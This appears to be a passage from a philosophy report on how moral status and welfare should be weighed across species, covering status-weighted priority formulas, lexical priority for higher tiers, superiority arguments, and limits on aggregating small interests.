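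Priority also depends on whether a being's maximum welfare is based on its capacity or its potential. Vallentyne, quoted in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, distinguishes capacity, which a being can exercise now, from potential, which it could exercise only after developing a capacity. For example, most adults can't play a simple piece on the piano but could learn to. A contented newborn may already be near the top of its present capacity, so a measure based on capacity gives it little priority. A measure based on potential gives it more, but would also give more to a pig that engineers could one day enhance.

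Some economists also reject this approach. In *Toward a theory of ecosystem well-being*, Fleurbaey and Leppanen (2021) criticize their colleagues for valuing ecosystems only for their services to people, and look for ways to compare welfare across species. They argue against normalizing by each species' capacities and for taking account of individuals' preferences and specializations.

### Elves and Greenland sharks

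Crummett replies that Kagan's view has the same problem. In fantasy stories, elves have roughly the same mental abilities as humans but live many times longer. Kagan bases status mainly on mental abilities, so on his view elves and humans have about the same status. Humans are much worse off because their lives are so much shorter, so egalitarian, prioritarian and desert principles all imply that society should heavily favor them to compensate, but readers of these stories don't think it should. An elf who followed part of Kagan's reasoning might even conclude that humans must have a lower status, since otherwise elves would owe them so much.

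Crummett thinks people react this way because they tend to discount inequalities that nobody caused. If elves lived longer only because society had given them the resources to do so, the gap would seem unjust. Similarly, people object to a gap in life expectancy that results from racism, but much less to one that results from good genes. Philosophers disagree about whether this tendency is justified. Luck egalitarians think undeserved natural disadvantages create claims, while social egalitarians care about oppression and hierarchy between people.

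Kagan has a problem whether or not people are right to discount natural inequalities. If they are right, a unitarian can also discount the gap between mice and people. If they are wrong, the intuition about elves is mistaken, and Kagan has little reason to trust the similar intuition about mice.

Crummett gives an example with Greenland sharks for readers who distrust examples with elves. These sharks live for three to five hundred years, while mice live for a year or two. Suppose the sharks have about the same mental abilities as mice. They may then be hundreds of times better off, yet few people would think that a zookeeper had a strong reason to improve the mouse enclosure to make up for this. Hierarchy can't explain this, because the two animals would have the same status. Kagan could say that both have weak claims because both have low status. Crummett answers that a mouse's intense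 suffering still seems quite serious, and that it would be odd if low status weakened distributive claims much more than it weakened the importance of suffering.

This is a good argument against relying on the mouse intuition alone, but it may overstate how far people discount natural disadvantages. Many people think that society owes extra help to someone born with a painful disease, even though nobody caused it. If natural disadvantages matter to some extent among humans, a unitarian who applies the same view to mice should feel at least some pull toward helping the mouse. Someone who feels none needs another explanation, and the mouse's low status is one candidate.

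### Adjusting the principles for status

Kagan thinks that if distribution matters for people, it is hard to see why it should stop mattering for mice. He proposes making distributive principles sensitive to status. On this proposal, according to the abstract of *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, an animal has a weaker distributive claim than a person at the same level of welfare.

Sufficientarians would adjust for status by setting a lower baseline for beings of lower status. A mouse may be far below the baseline for a person and still be above the baseline for a mouse. If it falls below its own baseline, its shortfall is smaller than it would be against a person's baseline. For desert theorists, people might deserve more welfare than mice just because they are people. Kagan suggests analogous changes for equality and priority.

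Crummett doubts that Kagan can escape the examples with elves and sharks by adopting sufficientarianism, on which nobody has a distributive claim if everyone is above the baseline for their status. On Kagan's view mental abilities set the baseline, so humans and elves share one. But elves would think that an elf who died at eighty had been denied a good enough life, and humans don't think this about a human who dies at eighty. At most one of these judgments can be right. To trust the human judgment, we would have to suppose that humans happen to live about as long as the true baseline requires, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The true baseline could instead be much lower than people think, but then many inequalities among humans would be unobjectionable too, and Kagan's argument depends on people being roughly right about those.

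In his chapter, Kagan also points out problems specific to the modified priority view. A prioritarian needs to give more detail than a sufficientarian because *s* could go in several places in the formula, with very different results.

### Where to put status in the formula

A prioritarian can multiply by status before or after applying *f*, and can also divide by status. The table gives the break-even number for each rule in the running example, using three priority functions. The logarithm gives more priority to the worse off than the square root does, and −1/*w* gives more still.

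| Rule | *f* = √*w* | *f* = log *w* | *f* = −1/*w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No status: *f*(*w*) | 12.4 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Multiply outside: *s* × *f*(*w*) | 1,241 | 311 | 20 |
| Multiply inside: *f*(*s* × *w*) | 124 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| Divide inside: *f*(*w*/*s*) | 1.24 | 3.1 | 20 |
| Divide inside, multiply outside: *s* × *f*(*w*/*s*) | 124 | 311 | 2,000 |

A break-even number below 1 means the gain to a single simple being is worth more than the gain to the sophisticated being. With the plain multiplier, which gives no priority to the worse off, the break-even number was 5,000.

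Multiplying outside is the easiest to understand. It leaves the simple being at its actual level of welfare but counts it as a hundredth of a being, so the break-even number is always 100 times what it would be without status weights. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes weights of this kind, which might depend on brain size or neuron count. It also notes an ethical objection that such measures would give some humans a reduced weight too.

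Multiplying inside has two opposing effects. It shrinks the simple being's gain to a hundredth of its size, because welfare of 4 and 5 becomes 0.04 and 0.05. But it also gives the being more priority, because a being at 0.04 seems much worse off than a being at 4. With the square root, this extra priority makes each unit of adjusted welfare count ten times as much. Together, the two effects divide the value of the gain by 10, which raises the break-even number from 12.4 to 124.

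Dividing inside has the opposite effect. The simple being goes from 400 to 500, so it seems better off than the sophisticated being and loses priority. With the square root, each unit counts for a tenth as much, but the gain is 100 units instead of 1. Its value therefore rises tenfold, and the break-even number falls to 1.24. This rule would strengthen the simple beings' claims even if a hierarchy theorist chose it to reduce them.

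Multiplying by *s* outside as well cancels the magnification but keeps the loss of priority, which gives 124 again. This matches the result of multiplying inside only by coincidence. If *f*(*w*) = *w*^*p*, with *p* between 0 and 1, multiplying inside scales the value of a simple being's gain by *s*^*p*, while the combined rule scales it by *s*^(1 − *p*). These factors are equal only when *p* is one half, as it is for the square root.

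If *f* is the logarithm, status cancels out when it appears only inside *f*. The logarithm of *s* × *w* is log *s* + log *w*, and log *s* is the same whether or not the agent helps. Status also cancels out with *w*/*s*. So a prioritarian who uses the logarithm has to put status outside *f* for it to make any difference in a fixed population.

The effects of multiplying and dividing inside also reverse at the logarithm. With −1/*w*, the extra priority from seeming worse off is larger than the shrinkage of the gain, so multiplying inside lowers the break-even number from 0.2 to 0.002. On this rule, the lower a being's status, the more its gains count. So a hierarchy theorist who applies priority to "status-adjusted welfare" must also specify how strong the priority is, because that determines whether low-status beings are discounted.

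We can also test the rules on the case behind Kagan's argument, in which a thriving simple being at 4 and a struggling sophisticated being at 50 could each gain one unit. With the square root and no status, the simple being's unit counted 3.4 times as much. If *s* multiplies outside the square root, the sophisticated being's unit counts about 30 times as much. If *s* multiplies inside it, or on the combined rule, the sophisticated being's unit counts about 3 times as much. If *s* only divides inside it, the simple being's unit counts 34 times as much, which makes the supposed absurdity worse.

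Multiplying inside gives the verdict Kagan wants here, but for a strange reason. It treats the thriving simple being as if its welfare were 0.04, far below its actual level. This gives the being extra priority, but the reduction in the size of its gain outweighs that priority. The combined rule, *s* × *f*(*w*/*s*), is closer to the original thought that a mouse isn't badly off merely because it has less than a person. It treats the simple being as if its welfare were 400, which makes it better off than a sophisticated being at 50. If status rises in proportion to capacity for welfare, the combined rule is also a relative measure of the kind discussed above.

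However, the combined rule makes status affect only priority. If there is no priority, *f* is a straight line, *s* × (*w*/*s*) is just *w*, and the rule reduces to the unitarian's plain sum. Kagan also thinks the value of welfare itself should depend on status, as in the case of the two toothaches. Multiplying the combined rule by *s* again would give both effects and raise the break-even number to about 12,400. This is more than the plain multiplier's 5,000, so under this rule, giving priority to the worse off would make the simple beings count for less.

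### When welfare is negative

The square root and the logarithm are not defined for negative numbers, so a prioritarian who uses either needs another function for lives that contain more bad than good. *Eigenism* (2026), which weights each being's *f*(*w*) by a measure of connectedness, adds a separate extension for this reason. Using −√|*w*| below zero would give priority to the less miserable being, because going from −100 to −99 would add about 0.05, while going from −1 to 0 would add 1.

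The function *f*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*w*/100) works at every level. The next table uses it to compare the simple beings in the running example with simple beings in misery, who would rise from −40 to −39. The sophisticated being still goes from 50 to 100.

| Rule | Simple beings go from 4 to 5 | Simple beings go from −40 to −39 |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(*w*) | 25 | 16 |
| *s* × *f*(*w*) | 2,496 | 1,608 |
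| *f*(*s* × *w*) | 2,388 | 2,377 |
| *f*(*w*/*s*) | 21 | almost 0 |
| *s* × *f*(*w*/*s*) | 2,061 | almost 0 |

If we ignore status, the break-even number falls by about a third when the simple beings are in misery, as a prioritarian would expect. This drop remains when we multiply by status outside, but almost disappears when we multiply inside, because a welfare of −40 becomes −0.4, which is hardly different from 0.04. Multiplying inside therefore gives a low-status being in agony practically no more priority than a contented one.

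Dividing welfare by *s* inside the function turns −40 into −4,000. With this function, the combined rule implies that a one-unit improvement for one miserable simple being would outweigh the gains of about six quadrillion sophisticated beings. A gentler function would give a less extreme number, but the distortion would be in the same direction, because dividing by a small *s* moves welfare away from zero. Contented simple beings then count as better off than they are, and miserable ones as worse off.

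Some people might welcome a moderate version of this, since it would discount an animal's pleasures while taking its agony very seriously. But anyone who puts status inside *f* has to say exactly where zero is for each kind of being, because multiplying or dividing changes every level except zero. A single multiplier outside *f* avoids that question and doesn't distort how badly off anyone is. These seem like good reasons to prefer it, although it can't by itself express the idea that a contented mouse isn't badly off.

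### Animals in economists' welfare functions

In economics, a social welfare function is a formula that ranks outcomes by everyone's welfare. Most include only humans, but exceptions go back to Francis Edgeworth in the nineteenth century. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how he used "natural weights" to compare the pleasures of different species. He also weighted groups of humans differently, according to how advanced he supposed them to be. This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants to base weights on mental sophistication.

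Espinosa and Treich (2025) tentatively propose a modern version in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*. Leaving aside adjustments for particular individuals, an animal contributes *a* × *g*(*φ* × *u*) to the total. Here *u* is the animal's utility on a standard scale, say from 0 to 1, and *φ* is its species' "utility potential", which converts *u* into units that are comparable across species. The function *g* can be a priority function, and *a* is a moral weight. In this report's terms, *φ* × *u* is welfare and *a* is status, so this is the rule that multiplies by status outside the priority function.

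They note that *a* and *φ* play similar mathematical roles, though *a* expresses a moral choice and *φ* an empirical estimate. We can't tell the two apart from a person's trade-offs under the plain multiplier, but we can if *g* is concave. Suppose one person thinks that simple beings' welfare would rise from 4 to 5 and that their status is 0.01, while another thinks that their welfare would rise from 0.04 to 0.05 and that their status is 1. The plain multiplier gives both people a break-even number of 5,000. If *g* is the square root, the first person's number is 1,241 and the second person's is 124. The second number is smaller because the square root gives beings extra priority for having very little welfare, but not for having a low status.

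Espinosa and Treich also surveyed a representative sample of 1,526 people in France. Most respondents thought that public decisions should give animal suffering at least as much weight as an equal amount of human suffering, and 88% would weigh a cow's suffering and a chicken's equally. These answers count against Kagan's belief that common sense is hierarchical, at least for suffering. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, though, and most people's treatment of animals suggests a very different weight.

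Respondents seemed less interested in how welfare is distributed among animals. The survey described a policy that would slightly lower the welfare of the happiest animal, raise that of the least happy, and slightly increase the total. Only 38% called it desirable, and 49% called it neither desirable nor undesirable. Even someone who cared only about total welfare should have approved of the policy, so the indifferent respondents may not have been applying any consistent rule. Their answers therefore may not show that people limit priority for the worse off to humans.

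Other economists include animals only indirectly. *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare* (Fleurbaey and van Der Linden 2021) treats the welfare of other species as a public good that humans value to different degrees. Priority for the worse off then applies only among humans, but it still affects the animals. The paper proves that a social evaluator can't be egalitarian toward humans and also always follow their unanimous preferences. The evaluator can avoid this conflict by following unanimous preferences only when this doesn't reduce the welfare of other species. The paper also finds that egalitarianism and respect for unanimity together imply a kind of dictatorship by the humans who care most about other species.

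## Absolute priority for a higher tier of status

Multipliers and priority functions give a finite break-even number, whether it is 12, 5,000 or 50 million. Someone who thinks that no number of mice could outweigh a person needs a rule that gives no such number. The simplest is lexical priority, named after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

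A theorist who adopts lexical priority sorts beings into status tiers and compares options as follows:

1. Add up everyone's welfare separately within each tier.
2. Prefer the option with the higher total in the top tier.
3. If the top-tier totals are equal, compare the totals in the next tier down, and continue until one option comes out ahead.

Suppose the sophisticated being in the running example belongs to the top tier and the simple beings to the tier below. If we write the top-tier total first, helping the sophisticated being gives (100, 4*n*) and helping the simple beings gives (50, 5*n*). However large *n* is, the agent should help the sophisticated being, because 100 is more than 50.

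A very low status multiplier doesn't have this effect, since it only raises the break-even number. The two rules also respond differently to the size of the gain. If the sophisticated being stood to gain only 0.001 units, the lexical rule would still put it ahead of any number of simple beings, whereas with the multiplier of 0.01, helping one simple being would be worth ten times as much.

Lexical priority also differs from an infinite multiplier. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, point out that if one object has infinite value, it is hard to understand how two could be worth more. Under a lexical rule, the top-tier total is finite, so saving two people is better than saving one.

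A lexical rule would let animals' welfare decide a choice only when top-tier totals were exactly tied, so although it gives animals some weight in principle, they would have almost none in practice. For example, keeping hens outdoors instead of in cages slightly affects the price of eggs, and so the welfare of the people who buy them. Under the rule, that small effect would determine how the hens should be kept, however many there were. Under uncertainty, even a tiny chance of a gain to the top tier could take priority over animals' welfare.

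### Mill, Kant and Kazez

John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are better than others in this way. In a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, he says that if people who know two pleasures well prefer one and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure", then the one they prefer is superior in quality. Other philosophers have made similar claims about different goods. W. D. Ross, for instance, thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue.

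Mill ranked pleasures, not beings. Suppose only people can enjoy the higher pleasures. A person's enjoyment of poetry would then outrank the pleasure any number of mice get from eating, but the person's enjoyment of a warm bed would not, because mice can enjoy warmth too. A unitarian could accept this view, since it ranks pleasures the same way whoever has them.

Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, describes a modern version that gives each life two numbers, one for higher goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for lower goods, such as sensual pleasure. To compare two populations, one adds up each number separately and compares the totals for higher goods first. The arithmetic is the same as for status tiers, but the priority comes from what the goods contribute to a life. A lexical rule for status goes further, because it gives even a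 person's lower goods, such as a warm bed, precedence over everything that happens to mice.

Immanuel Kant's contrast between dignity and price is closer to a claim about status. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas something with dignity has no equivalent. Kant thought that rational beings have dignity and that animals don't. This fits the refusal to exchange a person for any number of mice, but it seems to count against exchanging people for one another too. A lexical rule, by contrast, adds up welfare within the top tier, so it allows five people's gains to outweigh one person's equal gain.

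A Kantian also doesn't have to reserve the top tier for people. According to *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves, but his philosophy can also support the view that painful or fatal experiments on animals are wrong.

Kazez, who refuses to trade a chimpanzee for a boatload of squirrels, reasons the same way about people. She thinks a human life is more valuable than the life of an aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle. But she writes, in a passage quoted in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, that "granting there's a ranking doesn't mean recognizing any exchange rate". One human life need not be worth 10, 100 or 1,000 aurochs lives. As with the squirrels, her reason is that the simpler lives lack valuable capacities, and adding more such lives doesn't supply those capacities.

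A herd of aurochs will never write a novel, but it could still contain enough other goods to be worth as much as a novelist's life. To rule this out, Kazez must also claim that no quantity of the goods in aurochs lives could match the goods they lack. Her account of why lives differ in value makes that claim harder to defend. In *Animalkind*, a review of her book, Varner reports that Kazez thinks a life is more valuable the fuller it is of satisfied desires, and that human capacities matter because they produce a great many desires. If so, a human life is better because it contains more of something that aurochs lives also contain, and enough aurochs could presumably have as much of it between them.

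Lexical priority doesn't follow from Kazez's claim that there is no exchange rate. One human life and a million aurochs lives might instead be impossible to compare, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

### Strong and weak superiority

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish two ways in which one item can be superior to another:

- *Strong superiority:* one of the higher items is better than any number of the lower items.
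- *Weak superiority:* some number of the higher items is better than any number of the lower items.

Strong superiority implies weak superiority, because a single higher item is then enough to outweigh any number of lower ones, but weak superiority doesn't imply strong. Suppose the combined value of the simple beings' gains could approach 120 but never exceed it. Enough of them could then outweigh one sophisticated being's gain of 50, but no number could outweigh three such gains, which are worth 150. The sophisticated being's gain would be weakly but not strongly superior.

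If neither kind of superiority holds, then for any number of the higher items, some number of the lower ones is at least as good. Nonzero status multipliers have this property. Under the lexical rule, any gain to a top-tier being is strongly superior to any gain to a lower-tier being.

### A chain of slightly different minds

Imagine a long series of minds, from an ordinary person's to a mouse's, in which each is slightly less sophisticated than the one before. It might remember slightly less, or plan slightly less far ahead. Evolution has produced something similar, since people and mice share distant ancestors and the offspring in each generation differed little from their parents.

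Let *g*₁ be a gain of one unit of welfare for the person, *g*₂ the same gain for the next mind, and so on down to *g*ₙ for the mouse. Suppose *g*₁ is strongly superior to *g*ₙ. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that some gain in the series must then be at least weakly superior to the next. Their proof assumes completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It follows that if A is at least as good as B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

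1. Since *g*₁ is strongly superior to *g*ₙ, one *g*₁ is better than any number of *g*ₙ.

2. If *g*₁ is weakly superior to *g*₂, we have found the pair we were looking for.

3. If it isn't, then no number of *g*₁ is better than every number of *g*₂. In particular, there must be some number of *g*₂, say *k*, that one *g*₁ is not better than. By completeness, *k* of *g*₂ are at least as good as one *g*₁.

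4. One *g*₁ is better than any number of *g*ₙ. By transitivity, *k* of *g*₂ are therefore also better than any number of *g*ₙ, so *g*₂ is weakly superior to *g*ₙ.

5. We can now repeat the argument with *k* of *g*₂ in place of one *g*₁. Either *g*₂ is weakly superior to *g*₃, or some number of *g*₃ is better than any number of *g*ₙ. At each step, we either find a suitable pair of neighbours or move one place down the series.

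6. The series is finite. If we haven't found a pair earlier, we eventually reach the mind just before the mouse, and some number of gains to that mind is better than any number of gains to the mouse. These two minds are then the pair.

Step 3 needs completeness because, if two options can be incomparable, *k* of *g*₂ might not be at least as good as one *g*₁ even though one *g*₁ is not better than *k* of *g*₂. Step 4 needs transitivity to carry the comparison with the mouse down the series. The proof doesn't use any assumption about how the value of many gains depends on the value of each. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove a weaker result without completeness: there is some number of one item that no number of the next item is *better* than.

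### How sharp the break must be

Weak superiority between neighbours can be fairly mild. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate this with three items worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further item of the same kind adds half as much value as the one before. We can think of these as gains to three kinds of mind. Any number of the lowest gains is worth less than 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, so one of the highest gains, worth 5, is strongly superior to them. But three of the middle gains are worth 5.25, more than one of the highest, and three of the lowest are worth 3.5, more than one of the middle.

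So the highest gain is strongly superior to the lowest, although no gain is strongly superior to the next. The example still has the weak superiority between neighbours that the theorem requires, because two of the highest gains are worth 7.5 and the middle gains can never add up to more than 6.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz had already concluded in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) that such breaks are unavoidable but less drastic than other philosophers had suggested. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* applies the result to bad things. Strong superiority can hold between the ends of a series without holding between neighbours. So even if enough of each pain is worse than one slightly more intense pain, it doesn't follow that enough mild pains are worse than torture.

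Defenders of status tiers can't use this result, because their rule adds up welfare within each tier. It therefore satisfies a principle Thornley calls Separability, on which adding the same beings with the same welfare to both options doesn't change how the options compare. Given Separability, weak superiority implies strong superiority. Suppose one gain to a mind just above the line is no better than a million gains to minds just below it. If we add another gain above the line to both sides, two gains above the line are no better than one above it and a million below. The remaining gain above the line is itself no better than another million below, so two gains above the line are no better than two million below. Repeating this shows that any number of gains above the line is no better than a million times as many below it, so gains above the line aren't even weakly superior.

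A lexical rule for status must therefore treat some pair of almost identical minds so differently that the smallest gain to one takes priority over any gains to any number of minds like the other. The second mind might differ only in remembering things for slightly less time.

### Is the line arbitrary?

In *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, Jason Schukraft objects to such lines. He thinks a gap in value may not be strange in itself, but that putting it at any particular point would be unjustifiably arbitrary. We might suppose that meerkats are happier than squirrels but less happy than chimpanzees. If one chimpanzee's happiness outweighs that of any number of squirrels, on which side of the gap do meerkats fall? He adds that if only happiness matters, there is no difference in kind between a chimpanzee's happiness and a squirrel's that could explain the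 gap.

The second point doesn't always hold. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a hedonist can accept superiority without different kinds of pleasure, provided that further mild pleasures add less and less value. But a theorist who adds up welfare within tiers can't assume that value diminishes in this way, so Schukraft's objection still applies to the lexical rule.

A defender might reply that the minds on either side of the line do differ in kind. Thornley describes a similar reply about lives, that a small change in the facts can greatly change a life's value if it makes the life no longer autonomous or meaningful. The line between minds could likewise have a principled location, such as the ability to evaluate norms or what *Moral Status* calls narrative identity, a being's understanding of itself as persisting over time and having a life story.

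But these abilities also develop gradually. According to Varner, even Kazez believes that thinking, self-awareness, freedom and morality all come in degrees. Thornley objects that appealing to a large difference in value hides the problem instead of solving it, because the two lives may still differ only by a second of pain. Similarly, a child acquires a life story gradually, and it is hard to believe that the child's pain could jump from counting for almost nothing against an adult's to counting equally.

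A principled line may also fall in the wrong place. Newborns don't have narrative identities, so a lexical rule based on narrative identity would rank a newborn's agony below an adult's itch. The textbook chapter avoids this because it uses narrative identity as a basis for rights, not for how much pain counts, and argues on other grounds that some humans without it should have rights too. A defender of tiers could put all humans in the top one, but would then have to explain why some humans' lower abilities don't matter when a mouse's do. Dividing humans into higher and lower can also lead to racist views. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that Hastings Rashdall's 1907 version of a lexical view has a racist twist.

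Another reply is that the line is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, yet some people are clearly bald. Similarly, people might clearly be in the top tier and mice clearly below it, with no fact about where the line falls between them. This makes the lexical rule less arbitrary, since nobody has to defend an exact location. But as Thornley reports, Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz think vagueness doesn't remove the problem. On standard accounts of vagueness, it is still true that some item in the series is strongly superior to its neighbour, even if there is no fact about which one. Other philosophers find this acceptable.

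One could also give up completeness and hold that a billion gains just below the line are neither better nor worse than one gain just above it, nor equally good. If an agent may choose any option that isn't worse than another, they could then help either the one or the billion.

This is more plausible than saying that the agent must help the one, but it requires an unusual kind of incomparability. Thornley compares it with an ordinary case in which two jobs offer the same salary, but one is worse because it requires an extra minute of work a week. Raising the worse job's salary might make the two jobs incomparable, but raising it further would make it the better job. By contrast, increasing the number of beings helped below the line between tiers can make the options incomparable but can never make helping those beings better.

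One can also reject transitivity or Separability. Without transitivity, each option in a series could be better than the next while the last is better than the first, leaving no best option. Without Separability, the break between neighbours can be merely weak, as in the example with values of 5, 3 and 2. But the right choice between helping a person and helping some mice might then depend on the number of mice the choice doesn't affect.

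Finally, a defender could argue that everyone has to accept sharp breaks somewhere. Thornley makes this argument about views on which enough good lives of any kind can outweigh any population. These views still imply that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. A barely good life can be turned into a bad one by adding pain one second at a time. If all populations are comparable, some life in this series must be better than any number of lives like the next one.

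There is a similar break in moral standing. If people have standing and thermostats don't, then somewhere in a series from one to the other, a being that counts for something will come just before one that counts for nothing. This shows that a sharp break isn't enough to refute a view. However, the being just above that line might count for almost nothing, so the line's exact position might matter little. The position of a lexical line matters a great deal when the beings on either side can both suffer terribly.

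### Mild discomfort against agony

The arbitrariness objection concerns beings near the line, but the lexical rule also has implausible implications for beings far from it, because it puts the top tier first even when its members have very little at stake. Imagine that a person's welfare would rise from 50 to 50.001 if they snapped their fingers to some music, but that this would cause each of 10,000 simple beings, who would otherwise be at 0, to suffer an agony of −50. The lexical rule favours snapping, which leaves the person at 50.001 and the simple beings at a total of −500,000, over not snapping, which leaves the person at 50 and the simple beings at 0.

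In *Constraints and Animals*, Nozick describes a case like this with 10,000 cows to show why animals must count for something. He also asks whether someone could inflict slight discomfort on a person to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. He suggests that the usual constraint against using a person in this way may relax for the sake of animals, though not as much as for the sake of people. Someone who thinks the constraint doesn't relax at all could still agree that it would be better if the animals didn't suffer, but a defender of the lexical rule can't, since the rule implies that the outcome is better if the person is comfortable and the animals are in agony.

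Donald VanDeVeer used the name Extreme Speciesism for the view that the most peripheral interests of humans override the most basic interests of animals. Sencerz (2023) rejects this view in *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals* because it implies that there is nothing wrong with torturing animals for pleasure. The lexical rule ranks beings by status instead of species, but if all humans are in the top tier and all animals below it, the two views agree about conflicts between human and animal interests. The rule does improve on giving animals a status of zero, because it implies that torturing squirrels makes the outcome worse if nobody in the top tier benefits, but even the torturer's slight enjoyment would outweigh the squirrels' suffering.

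A defender might refuse to count enjoyment of cruelty. This wouldn't help with the person who snaps their fingers, though, because that person enjoys the music and not the animals' suffering.

### Priority only for grave interests

A natural fix is to give people absolute priority only when something important is at stake for them. According to Varner, Kazez asks whether a use of animals serves "serious and compelling" goals or "mere desires". She thinks people may kill animals for food if they would otherwise starve, but doubts that meat-heavy diets in rich countries serve a serious goal.

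VanDeVeer's own view, as Sencerz describes it, divides interests into three categories. Basic interests are in things a creature needs to function at all adequately, such as food and the absence of prolonged, intense pain. Serious interests are in things a creature can survive without, but only with difficulty or reduced well-being, such as flight for an eagle. Peripheral interests are in things like toys for a dog. VanDeVeer would permit sacrificing an animal's basic interest for a human's basic interest, or for a serious one if the animal has substantially lower psychological capacities, but not for a peripheral one. People on an overcrowded lifeboat could therefore throw a dog overboard to save themselves, but nobody could kill a wildebeest to make a fly-swatter from its tail.

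These verdicts are much more plausible than those of the unrestricted rule. But VanDeVeer's principle is about conflicts between one being and another, and doesn't settle what to do when one person's serious interest conflicts with the basic interests of a million dogs. If the permission applies to each dog separately, the person could sacrifice all of them. If the number of dogs matters, there might be an exchange rate between the person's interest and the dogs' interests after all.

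Approving of a particular trade-off doesn't show which of these is right. Kazez's main example of justified animal research is Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. About 100,000 monkeys died in its development, and the United States reported 57,000 cases of polio in 1952 alone. That is fewer than two monkeys per case, so someone could approve of the research while assigning monkeys a fairly high status. A better test would be a case where a million monkeys had to die to prevent one case of polio.

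One exact version of the repair compares people's grave interests first and uses status multipliers for everything else. In the running example, if the sophisticated being's gain of 50 is a grave interest, no number of simple beings can outweigh it. If the sophisticated being would gain only 0.5 units of comfort, the break-even number with a multiplier of 0.01 is 50 simple beings.

This rule also has consequences for trade-offs among people. Consider three claims:

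- One person's grave interest takes precedence over the agony of any number of animals.
- The agony of enough animals outweighs any given number of people's mild headaches.
- Enough people's mild headaches outweigh one person's grave interest.

These claims can't all be true if outweighing is transitive. Enough headaches would outweigh the grave interest, and enough animals in agony would outweigh those headaches, so the animals would outweigh the grave interest, which contradicts the first claim. Someone who accepts the repair therefore has to hold that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one person's grave interest. This limit on adding up small interests would apply even if everyone had the same status.

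The chain argument also applies to the repaired rule, because interests differ in gravity by small steps. Harms to a person can be arranged in a series from losing a leg to stubbing a toe, each only slightly less serious than the last. Somewhere in the series, preventing one harm takes precedence over preventing the agony of any number of animals, but preventing the next, slightly milder harm doesn't. The repair removes the most objectionable verdicts, but defenders of the rule must now justify a second dividing line.

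Some support for absolute priority may come from the thought that nobody should sacrifice a person to benefit animals. *Moral Status* accounts for this thought without a lexical rule, because it counts comparable interests equally and relies on rights to protect people from sacrifice. Animals with some awareness of themselves over time also have rights, though theirs are easier to override. An experimenter therefore could not infect a person against their will to save many mice, but a rescuer who could relieve either a person's mild discomfort or many mice's agony could help the mice.

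### If there were a tier above humans

The discussion so far has put humans in the top tier, but the same rule would give any beings of higher status absolute priority over humans. Suppose one such being, a super-patient, would be slightly more comfortable if eight billion humans suffered. If its welfare were multiplied by 1,000 and each human's by 1, the humans' suffering would easily outweigh its comfort. A lexical rule would instead put its comfort first and use human welfare only to break ties.

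In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers a scale with three levels of moral status. Beings of the highest status could not be sacrificed for anyone. Beings of the middle status could be sacrificed only for beings above them, and beings of the lowest status could be sacrificed for beings above them or for one another. Humans would have the middle status if beings from another galaxy were above them in the way that humans think they are above animals, though people usually assume that humans have the highest status and animals the lowest. Sencerz mentions a theological doctrine that goes further, on which God has absolute dominion over creation and humans have no valid claims against God.

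This matters to anyone who adopts a lexical rule to stop larger populations from outweighing humanity. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books, discusses moral principles that could radically lower humanity's priority if people applied them at face value to insects and AI systems. A lexical rule with humans at the top would prevent this, however many insects and AI systems there were. But if even one AI system had a higher status than humans, the rule would give humans no protection against its interests, including trivial ones.

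Defenders could reply that there is no tier above humans. Perhaps any being that passes a certain threshold, such as being able to reason about what to do, has the highest status there is. But not every argument for lexical priority is compatible with this reply. Kazez's argument relies on the claim that some valuable capacities never appear in an animal's life, however many animals there are. If some being had valuable capacities that never appear in a human life, the same argument would imply that no number of humans could be worth as much as that being.

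## Limits on adding up many small interests

The lexical rule ensures that no number of mice can outweigh a person, but it also puts the person's itch ahead of the mice's agony. Many people want a less extreme rule, under which numbers matter when each individual has a lot at stake, but no number of trivial benefits can outweigh a life. One approach is to ignore claims that are too small compared with the strongest competing claim. Another is to count every gain but cap the combined value of low-status beings' gains.

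### Headaches, paraplegia and death

Suppose a health service can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or spare some number of people a mild headache. Many people would save the young adult however many headaches there were. But if the service could prevent paraplegia instead, they would think that enough cases should take priority over the one death. Utilitarians and most prioritarians can't accept the first judgement, because on their views enough headaches also outweigh the death.

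Partial aggregation fits both judgements, because it adds up small claims against a large one only if they are close enough to it in size. Frances Kamm defended an early version, the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. As Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, describes it, some gains and losses are too small to be included in a decision when others have much more at stake. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gives a more exact version called Aggregate Relevant Claims:

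1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim. The claim is stronger the more they would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
3. An agent should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

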